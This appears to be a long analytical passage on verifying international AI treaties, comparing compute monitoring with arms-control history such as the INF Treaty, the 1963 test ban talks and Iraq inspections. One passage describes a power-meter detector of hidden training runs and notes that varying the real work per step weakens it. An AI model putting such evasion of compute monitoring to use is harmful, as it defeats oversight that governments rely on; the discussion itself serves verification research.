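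The inspecting state needs at least a 47 per cent chance of detecting cheating. If inspections reveal little else, the inspected state can safely accept any chance of detection, up to 100 per cent. If they reveal a lot, it can't safely accept more than 40 per cent. In that case no level of access satisfies both states, even though both would save money by agreeing and it's possible that neither has cheated.

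In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing that helped an attacker, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of any cheating at once and would be no less able to respond than if it had never signed. This result depends on false alarms being rare, because a state gains less from complying if others may punish it anyway.

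A state may refuse inspection to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that if inspectors discovered the shortage, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The naval powers did limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards without permission. A government today might similarly refuse to open its data centres because it has fewer working chips than its rivals assume.

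### Silos, fermenters and data centres

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Daley uses two dimensions proposed by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more secrets unrelated to the treaty a close inspection reveals.

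| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | What followed, or might follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | High | Low | Agreements that satellites could check |
| Nuclear fuel plants | Low | Low | Intrusive inspections that most states accept |
| Biotechnology | Low | High | A ban without standing inspections |
| AI data centres | High for large buildings, low for what the chips are doing | High | Agreement only if inspectors can check use without seeing much else |

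Daley places large computing clusters between silos and biotechnology, which is reasonable if the two halves of verification, completeness and correctness, are considered separately. Big data centres resemble silos for completeness, because satellites can spot them. They are closer to biotechnology for correctness, because an operator can switch chips from inference to training by starting another program, while a factory might need months to switch from airliners to bombers. The same cluster may also serve banks, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency.

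Data centres are still easier to inspect than fermenters. Samples from a fermenter may contain a company's proprietary strain of bacteria, whereas computers can check a data centre's digital records without any inspector reading them. There are also few large clusters, so a treaty body would have fewer sites to visit.

Limits on AI in weapons would be harder to check than limits on large training runs. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in such sensitive areas. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to restrict anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and neither government wanted the other's inspectors to examine satellites on which its armed forces depended.

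Treaty designers can ease the trade-off by keeping secrets away from the places inspectors visit. For example, they could require all training above the threshold to take place in halls that do no military work, although operators could then no longer move idle chips freely between jobs. Coe and Vaynman mention a far more drastic option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody had to tell civilian and military vehicles apart.

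### What inspectors could learn at an AI site

The declarations that Baker and colleagues describe would cover model weights, training code, training and usage data, and information about how the hardware is used. A rival that copied the weights would have the model without paying for the training run. It could also learn the training methods from the code and data, and a method that halves the compute needed for a given model is worth as much as having twice as many chips.

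Usage records could expose military work even if nobody read the content. For instance, a sudden rise in activity on an intelligence agency's machines might reveal that an operation was about to begin.

Daley adds that inspectors could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are. Suppose a country declares 300,000 chips, but its network plans show that only 40,000 are connected well enough to train one model together. A rival considering a race would learn it had more time than it thought, and a rival considering sabotage would learn which connections to cut.

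Better sensors don't necessarily make a state more willing to accept inspection. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that technology makes agreements easier when it lets a state see more from outside its rival's territory, because the rival then gives up nothing new by signing. Equipment that needs the rival's consent helps only if the rival has what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that it can confirm what the equipment is able to collect and what it has collected. A camera with a fixed low resolution offers more of this control than one whose resolution an operator can adjust.

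A state has good reason to suspect that inspectors may also gather intelligence. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component during the Cold War, and both governments quietly accepted it. The inspecting state can also find it awkward to prove the limits of its sensors, because it may have to explain how they work.

Power meters are a promising example for AI. In synchronous training, all the chips work through a step and exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm in readings taken outside the chips. Over a long run, the detector took less than a day to catch most attempts to hide training within declared inference. The only disguise that weakened it was varying the amount of real work in each step.

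This kind of meter reveals far less than a full log, since it needs neither weights nor data. But the length of each step may give an expert clues about the model's size or the network's speed. More sensitive instruments could reveal more. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites research on remotely inferring a model's architecture from the electromagnetic emissions of the chips that run it.

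Daley points out that even summary reports, taken as a series, may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns in chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. The verifier could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI. A cautious government therefore has to judge a check by what future systems might infer from it.

### Separating compliance from secrets

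In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. According to Coe and Vaynman, negotiators then saved the treaty by agreeing to monitor only a single production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

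Inspectors also had neutron detectors that could tell missile types apart, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes. The banned SS-20 carried three warheads and the permitted SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. The Americans accepted that this more limited access might miss some violations, but they signed the treaty in 1987 because they judged it sufficient.

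Daley wants AI monitoring to meet a similar standard, which he calls filterability. The treaty's technical body would specify what each check could reveal besides compliance, and test how much information leaked when a verifier repeated the check or combined it with other data. It would also limit how long anyone kept the records. The inspected state would receive auditable evidence of what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on.

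*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that partly protects the prover's secrets, because the verifier receives only hashes while the prover keeps the underlying data. By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires its technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, and the body "does not filter or withhold" any of it. Neither government would have to trust the body's judgement, but each would receive the other's secrets. The draft's penalties for leaks by staff would not prevent that.

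#### Measuring a leak

Nuclear scientists have faced the same problem with warheads. An inspector who can't look inside one may be unable to tell it from a fake, but looking inside would reveal its design. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that fear of such leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. It proposes comparing authentication methods by how much each would add to what an inspector already knows.

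Information theory measures in bits how much a check reveals. If an inspector thinks eight designs are equally likely before a check and only two afterwards, the check has revealed two bits (log2 8 - log2 2). A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so a thousand such answers could not reveal all of a one-terabyte model, which contains 8 trillion bits.

Small leaks of information can still matter if the verifier chooses the questions. It could ask whether a site has more than a certain number of chips, then change the number and ask again. Because each answer can halve the range, 20 answers would be enough to find the exact count among a million possibilities. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the question in advance, for example by letting the verifier ask only whether the site exceeds its declared capacity.

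*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system in which an AI auditor examines private files inside a protected computer and releases only signed conclusions. The system limits both the number of questions and how much information the answers can convey. However, one version sends some of the private data to the company that supplies the AI model. China would be very unlikely to agree to that if the company were American.

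Daley also cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which showed how to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He accepts the result for those tasks but doesn't think it shows that leakage could be filtered out across a whole treaty facing a hostile state. Such a state could combine the answers from many checks with satellite images, company hiring and chip deliveries, and no treaty safeguard can control what its intelligence agencies infer from other sources. It could also tamper with the equipment. Counting the bits leaked doesn't measure their importance either, since a single yes-or-no answer could reveal that a commercial data centre works for the navy.

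Harack is more optimistic in Lawfare, where he argues that privacy-preserving computation would let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. That is plausible for a single well-defined computation but much less certain for a treaty that requires thousands of checks over many years, particularly because Harack would not yet rely on confidential computing to protect state secrets.

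#### Third parties and staged disclosure

A neutral inspector could see everything and report only whether the state had complied. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* compares 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015 and finds that international bodies got access to broader areas, while inspectors from rival states concentrated on particular items. International bodies carried out 9 of the 13 kinds of challenge inspection, although they ran only 21 per cent of the mechanisms. This may mean that states are more willing to admit neutral inspectors, but the comparison is inconclusive because international bodies mostly work under treaties with many members. Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival may infiltrate the neutral body.

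A state could instead reveal its secrets gradually. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) proposes that a state commit to a complete declaration at the start but disclose the contents in stages. It uses North Korea as an example, since a full list of its nuclear sites could also serve as a list of targets. Under an AI treaty, a state could commit to a list of all its military clusters and reveal a few each year. It couldn't change the list later without being detected, and it could stop disclosing entries if the other side misused the first ones. But the verifier would have to wait years to learn whether the list was complete.

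### What a refusal reveals

A state may refuse inspection to protect its secrets, even if it has no violation to hide. For example, the American officials who backed away from "anytime anywhere" inspections were not necessarily hiding banned missiles. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating unless the state was also offered a check that would reveal much less, and refused that too.

*When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* argues that once both sides have audited an open-source mechanism that reveals only whether a claim is true, neither has a legitimate reason to refuse it. One of its examples is a cloud provider that promises not to train AI on its customers' data but rejects a machine that could confirm this without exposing anything else.

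The odds calculation used for anomalies shows how much it matters to offer a narrower check after a refusal. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. The rival refuses full access, and the government then offers a narrower check. The rates of behaviour in this table are invented.

| What the rival does | Cheats that would do it | Honest states that would do it | Chance that the rival is cheating |
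|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses full access | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Then refuses a narrow check that it believes is safe | 80% | 10% | 75% |
| Then refuses a narrow check that it does not trust | 80% | 40% | 43% |
| Then accepts the narrow check that it believes is safe | 20% | 90% | 8% |

A state's refusal of an inspection that could expose its secrets is only weak evidence of cheating. Refusing an inspection designed to protect those secrets can be much stronger evidence, but only if the refusing state itself believes the inspection is safe. If China distrusted an American sensor, its refusal would be no more suspicious just because the United States was confident in the sensor. The two governments would therefore learn more from equipment they had designed and tested together.

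Refusing a check, even a safe one, does not prove that a state is cheating. An honest government might refuse because it expects further demands to follow, or because accepting foreign inspectors would look weak at home. Some states that cheat also accept inspections, as the Soviet Union did when it allowed visits to Biopreparat in 1991. It also helps to see whether a state that rejects a check proposes another way to answer the same question.

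Even a suspicious refusal is mainly evidence about whether the state is breaking the treaty. It is much weaker evidence about the state's wider political aims, since a government may refuse because of what it believes about the inspectors' aims.

### Iraq before 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the biological, chemical and missile programmes, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Iraq obstructed many of the visits, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. The United States led an invasion in March 2003, and the American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no stockpiles. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

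Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared for his survival. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to the regime's security.

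Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was weak evidence that it was cheating. It obstructed them until 1995, while concealing most of its biological programme and parts of its nuclear one, and still did so after 1996, when it had no active programmes to hide. If analysts had begun with an 80 per cent estimate that Iraq was cheating, and obstruction was 1.1 times as likely from a cheating Iraq as from a compliant one, they should have raised the estimate only to about 81 per cent.

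Iraq's earlier deception gave American intelligence agencies good reason to start with a high estimate of the chance that it had an active programme. But Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies based their 2002 conclusion almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was skilled at concealment, they were not surprised to find little direct evidence. That reasoning is sound up to a point, but finding so little should still have lowered their estimate somewhat, unless they had no chance of detecting an active programme.

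In 2004, the Iraq Survey Group reported another motive: Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons. This became the usual explanation, but Coe and Vaynman reject it, citing Koblentz's finding that no evidence corroborates it and ample evidence contradicts it. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that UN inspectors would have shown Iran where Iraq was most vulnerable. He was describing a fear of exposure, like Britain's over its empty stores, rather than a bluff, though a prisoner's account of his own motives is weak evidence. Either motive would explain why a state without stockpiles refused to prove it had none.

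In February 1998, Iraq did accept a less intrusive arrangement, negotiated by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, under which diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. The first visits went ahead that spring, but Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM later in the year. By the reasoning above, accepting the visits was some evidence that the palaces held no weapons, although Iraq had time beforehand to move anything it wanted to hide.

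Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. That seems too confident. When inspectors returned in November 2002, Iraq generally gave them prompt access, including to presidential sites. By then the main dispute concerned old stocks of anthrax and nerve agent, which Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991 but could not fully document, and more access could not replace the missing records. A state that scrapped undeclared chips before an AI treaty took effect would have the same difficulty, unless it had kept the serial numbers and let outsiders witness the destruction.

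## Why governments and experts disagree about compliance

In early 2003, UN Security Council members heard the same reports from the inspectors in Iraq. The United States and Britain concluded that Iraq was still not complying and that more inspections would not change this. France, Germany and Russia concluded that the inspections were working and should continue.

Governments and experts disagree about compliance for four main reasons. They start with different expectations of the suspected state, want different amounts of certainty, and have different theories of why states keep treaties. Some also have evidence that they can't show to the others. Sharing all the evidence would remove only this last cause.

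### Different expectations of a rival

The earlier calculations with flags showed that two observers who expect different behaviour from a rival will usually still disagree after seeing the same anomaly. Such expectations often follow political lines. In Wellen and Ford's *An Exchange on Arms Control Verification*, the former US official Christopher Ford describes American conservatives as less trusting than liberals of an adversary's good faith. He thinks they also doubt that a state will obey a rule simply because breaking it is illegal. He adds that a government which trusted a rival's intentions would hardly need arms control. If so, states will mostly negotiate such treaties with the rivals they trust least, and suspicion will be high before any monitoring begins.

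Governments can sincerely hold opposing expectations. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Allan Krass compared American and Soviet attitudes in the early disarmament talks. The United States saw a promise to disarm without adequate controls as an empty gesture, while the Soviet Union saw inspections of a country that had not yet disarmed as espionage.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University describes a similar split over AI in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong writes that Beijing can't separate safety tests built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in safety pledges that no outsider can check. Dong thinks each position hardens the other.

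### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 are the standard example of governments wanting different amounts of certainty. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three.

A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed inspections informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing Washington would accept two to four a year. Dean maintained he had said eight to ten. So when Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy in December 1962 to accept the lower figure, he thought he was agreeing to an American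 offer.

American officials also disagreed among themselves. In February 1963, CIA director John McCone described a talk with William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, in a *Memorandum for the File* (1963), since published by the U.S. State Department. Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might rule out as many as half. The official American demand was ten inspections, but Foster considered six acceptable. By March, the American delegation was asking for seven.

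The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that inspectors catch at least one secret test, which shows why these numbers mattered. It assumes that 25 suspicious events remain each year, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they always recognise a nuclear test when they visit one.

| Inspections a year | If one of the 25 events is a test | If six of the 25 are tests |
|---|---|---|
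| 3 | 12% | 58% |
| 6 | 24% | 85% |
| 7 | 28% | 90% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |

According to McCone's memorandum, at least six tests were needed to turn one experimental American device into a weapon of limited effectiveness. A government that feared a single secret test should have considered both three and seven inspections too few. One that feared only a series of tests might have accepted either number, particularly if real inspectors could do better than choosing at random.

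Foster was mainly worried about a series of tests. He thought the Soviet Union could probably hide one or a few small tests, but not enough of them to matter. McCone was unconvinced, pointing out that Foster was relying heavily on intercepted communications, which the Soviet Union could cut off by using land lines. He also objected that France and China would remain outside the treaty, a problem that no number of inspections in the Soviet Union could solve.

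The two governments also had not agreed on what an inspection was. At the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in March 1963, an American delegate quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk's question, "the number of what?" Some Americans thought their government was asking for too much. The Harvard Crimson argued that month that advances in seismology had made the demand for inspections look unwarranted.

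In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three on-site inspections a year. As Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, he compared American assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The negotiators then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but underground testing continued for three more decades.

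#### Adequacy as a political decision

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) concludes that governments agree on verification when the key people at home and abroad want a treaty and think that checking it won't cost too much. Opponents can exploit the real difficulties of verification to block an agreement they dislike for other reasons. Her history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily, so by then better seismometers alone would not have produced a treaty.

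An objection can be politically useful and still be technically correct. Daley gives the example of cavity decoupling, a real method of muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that made it easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. The physics did not settle how much risk of a hidden test a government should accept.

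American officials have tried to define how much risk is acceptable. In 1988, Paul Nitze, one of Ronald Reagan's arms control advisers, told the Senate that verification was "effective" if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This standard sensibly does not require catching every breach, but officials can still disagree about whether the same sensors meet it. One may think a secret training run matters only above 10^26 FLOP, while another fears a run of 10^24. They may also disagree about whether 30 days' notice is enough time to respond.

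Ford (2021), in *Some Thoughts on Modern Arms Control Challenges*, calls the necessary degree of assurance "basically a policy decision". He compares three nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, of which the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) had the strictest verification. The George W. Bush administration added no verification measures to the Moscow Treaty of 2002, and the Obama administration chose something in between for New START in 2010. The political relationship changed between 1991 and 2002, while the technology for counting missiles did not get worse.

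A comparison of 31 arms control agreements also suggests that politics plays a role. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored each agreement's verification provisions from 0 to 100 by combining six features, including the number of mechanisms, how much inspectors could see and whether inspections happened automatically.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
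| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 53.7 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. Biological weapons are extremely dangerous, but their treaty has one of the lower scores. Wan and colleagues think the political conditions of each negotiation explain the exceptions better than the weapons' danger does. The superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

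The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose during a two-day research event. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, so a treaty that satellites can check well may score poorly. The Antarctic Treaty's low score is particularly odd, because the treaty lets observers visit any part of Antarctica at any time. Users can change the weights in the online version of the index, but it would still count written provisions rather than measure how often those provisions catch cheating.

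### How fear of spying can feed doubt

The amount of certainty a government wants can change in response to how much access it gets. Daley describes a loop with four steps:

1. A state fears what its rival could learn from monitoring data, so it restricts access.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the state is complying.
3. The treaty's opponents in the rival country use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
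4. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

Daley expects AI to speed this up. Better software can extract both more evidence of compliance and more secrets from limited data, so a state that knows this will restrict access further. Rapid progress in training methods adds to the doubt, since critics can always ask whether the agreed threshold still covers the models that matter.

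The loop is plausible but not inevitable. In the 1963 talks, the United States lowered its demand from ten inspections to seven even though the Soviet Union never offered more than three. Having to accept the same inspections in return can also lead a government to moderate its demands, as it did with the American demand for "anytime anywhere" missile inspections.

Negotiators can also escape the loop by leaving out whatever requires the most intrusive checks, as they did with underground tests in the 1963 test ban. An AI treaty could begin by covering only training runs so large that satellites would probably find the sites, which would leave smaller runs unregulated.

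### Evidence that governments cannot share

Secrecy also complicated Foster's plan for a test ban. He wanted international analysts to examine readings from American monitoring stations, but the public in many of the host countries did not know what some of those stations were for. Using the data openly would have revealed the stations' purpose, so the United States might have had to build duplicates.

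Intelligence about AI would raise the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company secretly tells the CIA about an undeclared training run. US officials may be nearly certain of a violation, but publishing the account could get the engineer killed, and without it other governments would have only an accusation.

They would have good reason to be cautious. In February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim came largely from one defector, who later admitted lying. Governments keep sources secret to protect them, but this also keeps outsiders from checking the sources' claims for mistakes.

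Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, proposes a division of labour between national intelligence agencies and international inspectors. The agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret site, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit it and confirm or disprove the suspicion. The agencies therefore need to share intelligence with inspectors, although this is risky for both. In February 1993, for instance, the United States showed the IAEA's governing board satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the IAEA demanded access. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

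A tip becomes evidence everyone can use only if the accused state then lets inspectors in. The privacy-preserving computation that Harack describes in Lawfare could make this easier, but it would not help the accusing government prove that its spy was telling the truth.

### Why states keep treaties

Experts who agree on what happened may still disagree about why. In *On Compliance* (1993), the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because negotiating a treaty takes substantial resources and governments usually accept terms that suit them. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a government's inability to carry out its promises, or changes that take time to deal with. They recommended clarifying the rules and helping states comply, and expected sanctions to be of little use.

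Governments could breach an AI treaty in many ways without intending to cheat. The parties might disagree about whether generating training data counts as training, and a government might lack the staff to check every cloud company in its territory.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance may only show that treaties require little. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Suppose the largest training run that any company plans is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A ban on training above 10^27 FLOP would achieve perfect compliance without changing anything. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would force the company to cut that run's compute by 99.8 per cent, and the temptation to cheat would be far greater. Downs and colleagues concluded that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

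Selection is a related problem, because states tend to join treaties they already mean to keep. If 60 of 100 countries would avoid some practice anyway, and only those 60 sign a treaty against it, members will behave much better than non-members even though the treaty has had no effect.

Political scientists disagree about whether treaties change what governments do or mainly attract governments that would have complied anyway. They have tested this on an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the rule mostly kept it. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that the rule itself had little effect once she accounted for the conditions that led governments to accept it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had been similar before some of them accepted the rule, and still found an effect.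 A treaty between the United States and China would be harder to study because there would be no similar pair of countries outside it. Analysts would have to look for signs of changed plans, such as a laboratory cancelling a chip order after the treaty took effect.

These theories lead to different responses to the same anomaly. If a data centre fails to declare 5,000 chips, a follower of Chayes and Chayes would first ask whether the declaration form was unclear, while a follower of Downs and colleagues would ask how much the state could gain from hiding the chips. The second question matters more when a treaty demands more, so good compliance with a rule that only requires notice of large training runs would be weak evidence that the same states would obey a strict cap.

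Shallow agreements can still lead to deeper ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more to them.

### Whether an AI treaty could be verified

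The most hostile assessment is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* by Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who believe that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would enforce the rules on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent their enforcement in China. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible because the same model can do legal work in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, without any change that an inspector could see. They want the United States to restrict its rivals' access to chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people instead.

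Their historical evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, but they acknowledge that the other parties knew about these and lacked the will to act, which was a failure of enforcement. They also cite the Soviet Union's poor record. Its secret biological weapons programme supports their argument, but Soviet leaders also carried out some very demanding obligations. Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, records that the Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, and an American inspection team co-signed the report.

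Dodge and Hochberg are right that counting chips doesn't show inspectors what a model is used for. But a limit on large training runs depends on chips and electricity, which leave physical traces. Their alternative, export controls, also depends on the scarcity of chips. They describe how restricted chips may have been diverted through Singapore and how Chinese customers rent American chips through cloud services, so these controls also require somebody to track where chips go and who uses them.

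Their point about unequal enforcement is more persuasive. Journalists, courts and company employees would make it hard for the US government to cheat for long, and the Chinese government would face fewer such obstacles. A treaty that relied on each government to police itself could therefore favour China. This is a good argument for putting the same monitoring equipment in both countries, and for refusing a strict limit until the equipment works.

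In an Oxford Martin School study, Ben Harack and his coauthors are much more hopeful, though they do not claim that strict limits can be verified now. They assessed how verifiable several kinds of agreement were in 2025 and how verifiable they might be after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
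| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and his co-authors deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that training methods would improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses. Their optimism depends mainly on governments making the effort, and the pilot projects so far are small. The "yes" for data centres is therefore a forecast about engineering and politics, and Dodge and Hochberg could accept every "no" in the middle column.

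Shih and colleagues, who include researchers from the United States and China, take a more modest position in their November 2026 paper. They divide verification into approaches based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, and call for research that both countries could trust. They assume that specialists can make progress before their governments agree on limits. Their collaboration is some evidence for this, but they were not negotiating for their governments and did not have to share any secrets.

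Critics of *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint slowdown, doubt that technical progress would be enough. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification can't create a bargain that both sides want. Because the plan would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, it would be attractive in Beijing and probably unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a large American lead would have the opposite problem. Friedman notes that, by the plan's own analysis, the agreement has about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

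Friedman may be too quick to treat these interests as fixed. In 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, which few observers would have predicted five years earlier. But that agreement depended on a new Soviet leader with new priorities, and people designing a treaty can't assume that such a leader will appear.

Verification also depends on people interpreting the evidence honestly. Friedman's list of what the parties would still have to trust includes the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Whoever decides whether a power reading indicates a fault or a hidden project may have a career, a budget or a government to protect. The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests supports this concern, since American reviewers chose a smaller correction than their own data suggested.

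### The 9M729 missile

All four causes of disagreement contributed to the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The 1987 agreement banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the SS-20 and similar missiles under it. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, the US government announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

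American officials waited until November 2018 to explain publicly how they thought Russia had violated the INF Treaty. They said Russia had fired a missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long test flights from fixed launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so each test might have looked legal by itself. The case depended on showing that both tests involved the same missile, and the United States did not publish its evidence for that.

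NATO's members jointly endorsed the accusation in December 2018, more than four years after Washington first made it. The Dutch government said its own intelligence supported the finding, which was more useful to outsiders than another ally repeating the American account. But the public still had to rely on governments' descriptions of secret evidence.

Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019, it displayed a launcher and a missile container to journalists and foreign officers, but the United States and several allies stayed away. They missed little, because nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at its container. Inspectors would have needed to measure the fuel tank or see the flight data. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile defence launchers in Romania, which it said could fire banned cruise missiles.

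Officials also differed over how much the missile mattered, and they could disagree about this even if they accepted the same estimate of its range. In 2017, General Paul Selva, the second most senior American officer, told senators its deployment gave Russia no military advantage in Europe. Others in Washington thought tolerating any deliberate breach would make every other treaty with Russia worthless.

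Chayes and Chayes's theory explains part of the case. The rule on test launchers left room for argument, and circumstances had changed. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that Russia's neighbours could build missiles that Russia could not. But if the American account is right, Russia ran a careful sequence of tests that each looked legal, which suggests deliberate evasion. Downs and colleagues would have expected compliance problems, because the treaty was deep and the penalties were mild. Selection did not ensure compliance either, because it was the Soviet Union that chose to join in 1987, and Russia inherited the obligation with different leaders and different neighbours to worry about.

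Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures and that they caught the few known serious attempts to cheat, including the development of a banned type of missile. The missile case, under the INF Treaty, was a mixed success. US intelligence detected the missile without inspections, and Washington accused Russia before Russia was reported to have deployed it. That arguably met the first half of Nitze's standard, detecting a violation in time, but the response did not stop deployment. Ford, who believes Russia violated the treaty, argues that good verification is pointless if a government is unwilling to act on what it finds. Records of known failures are also limited evidence because they omit violations that nobody discovered.

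In October 2025, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the missile's range is now well over the old treaty limit. This makes the American accusation more likely to be true, although Russia could have extended the range after the treaty ended.

### What could narrow the disagreements

Joint technical trials would help most with disputes about what monitoring can detect. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring nuclear explosions. Negotiators later used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is advancing too quickly for a process that long, so he recommends short cycles of testing, which could begin unofficially.

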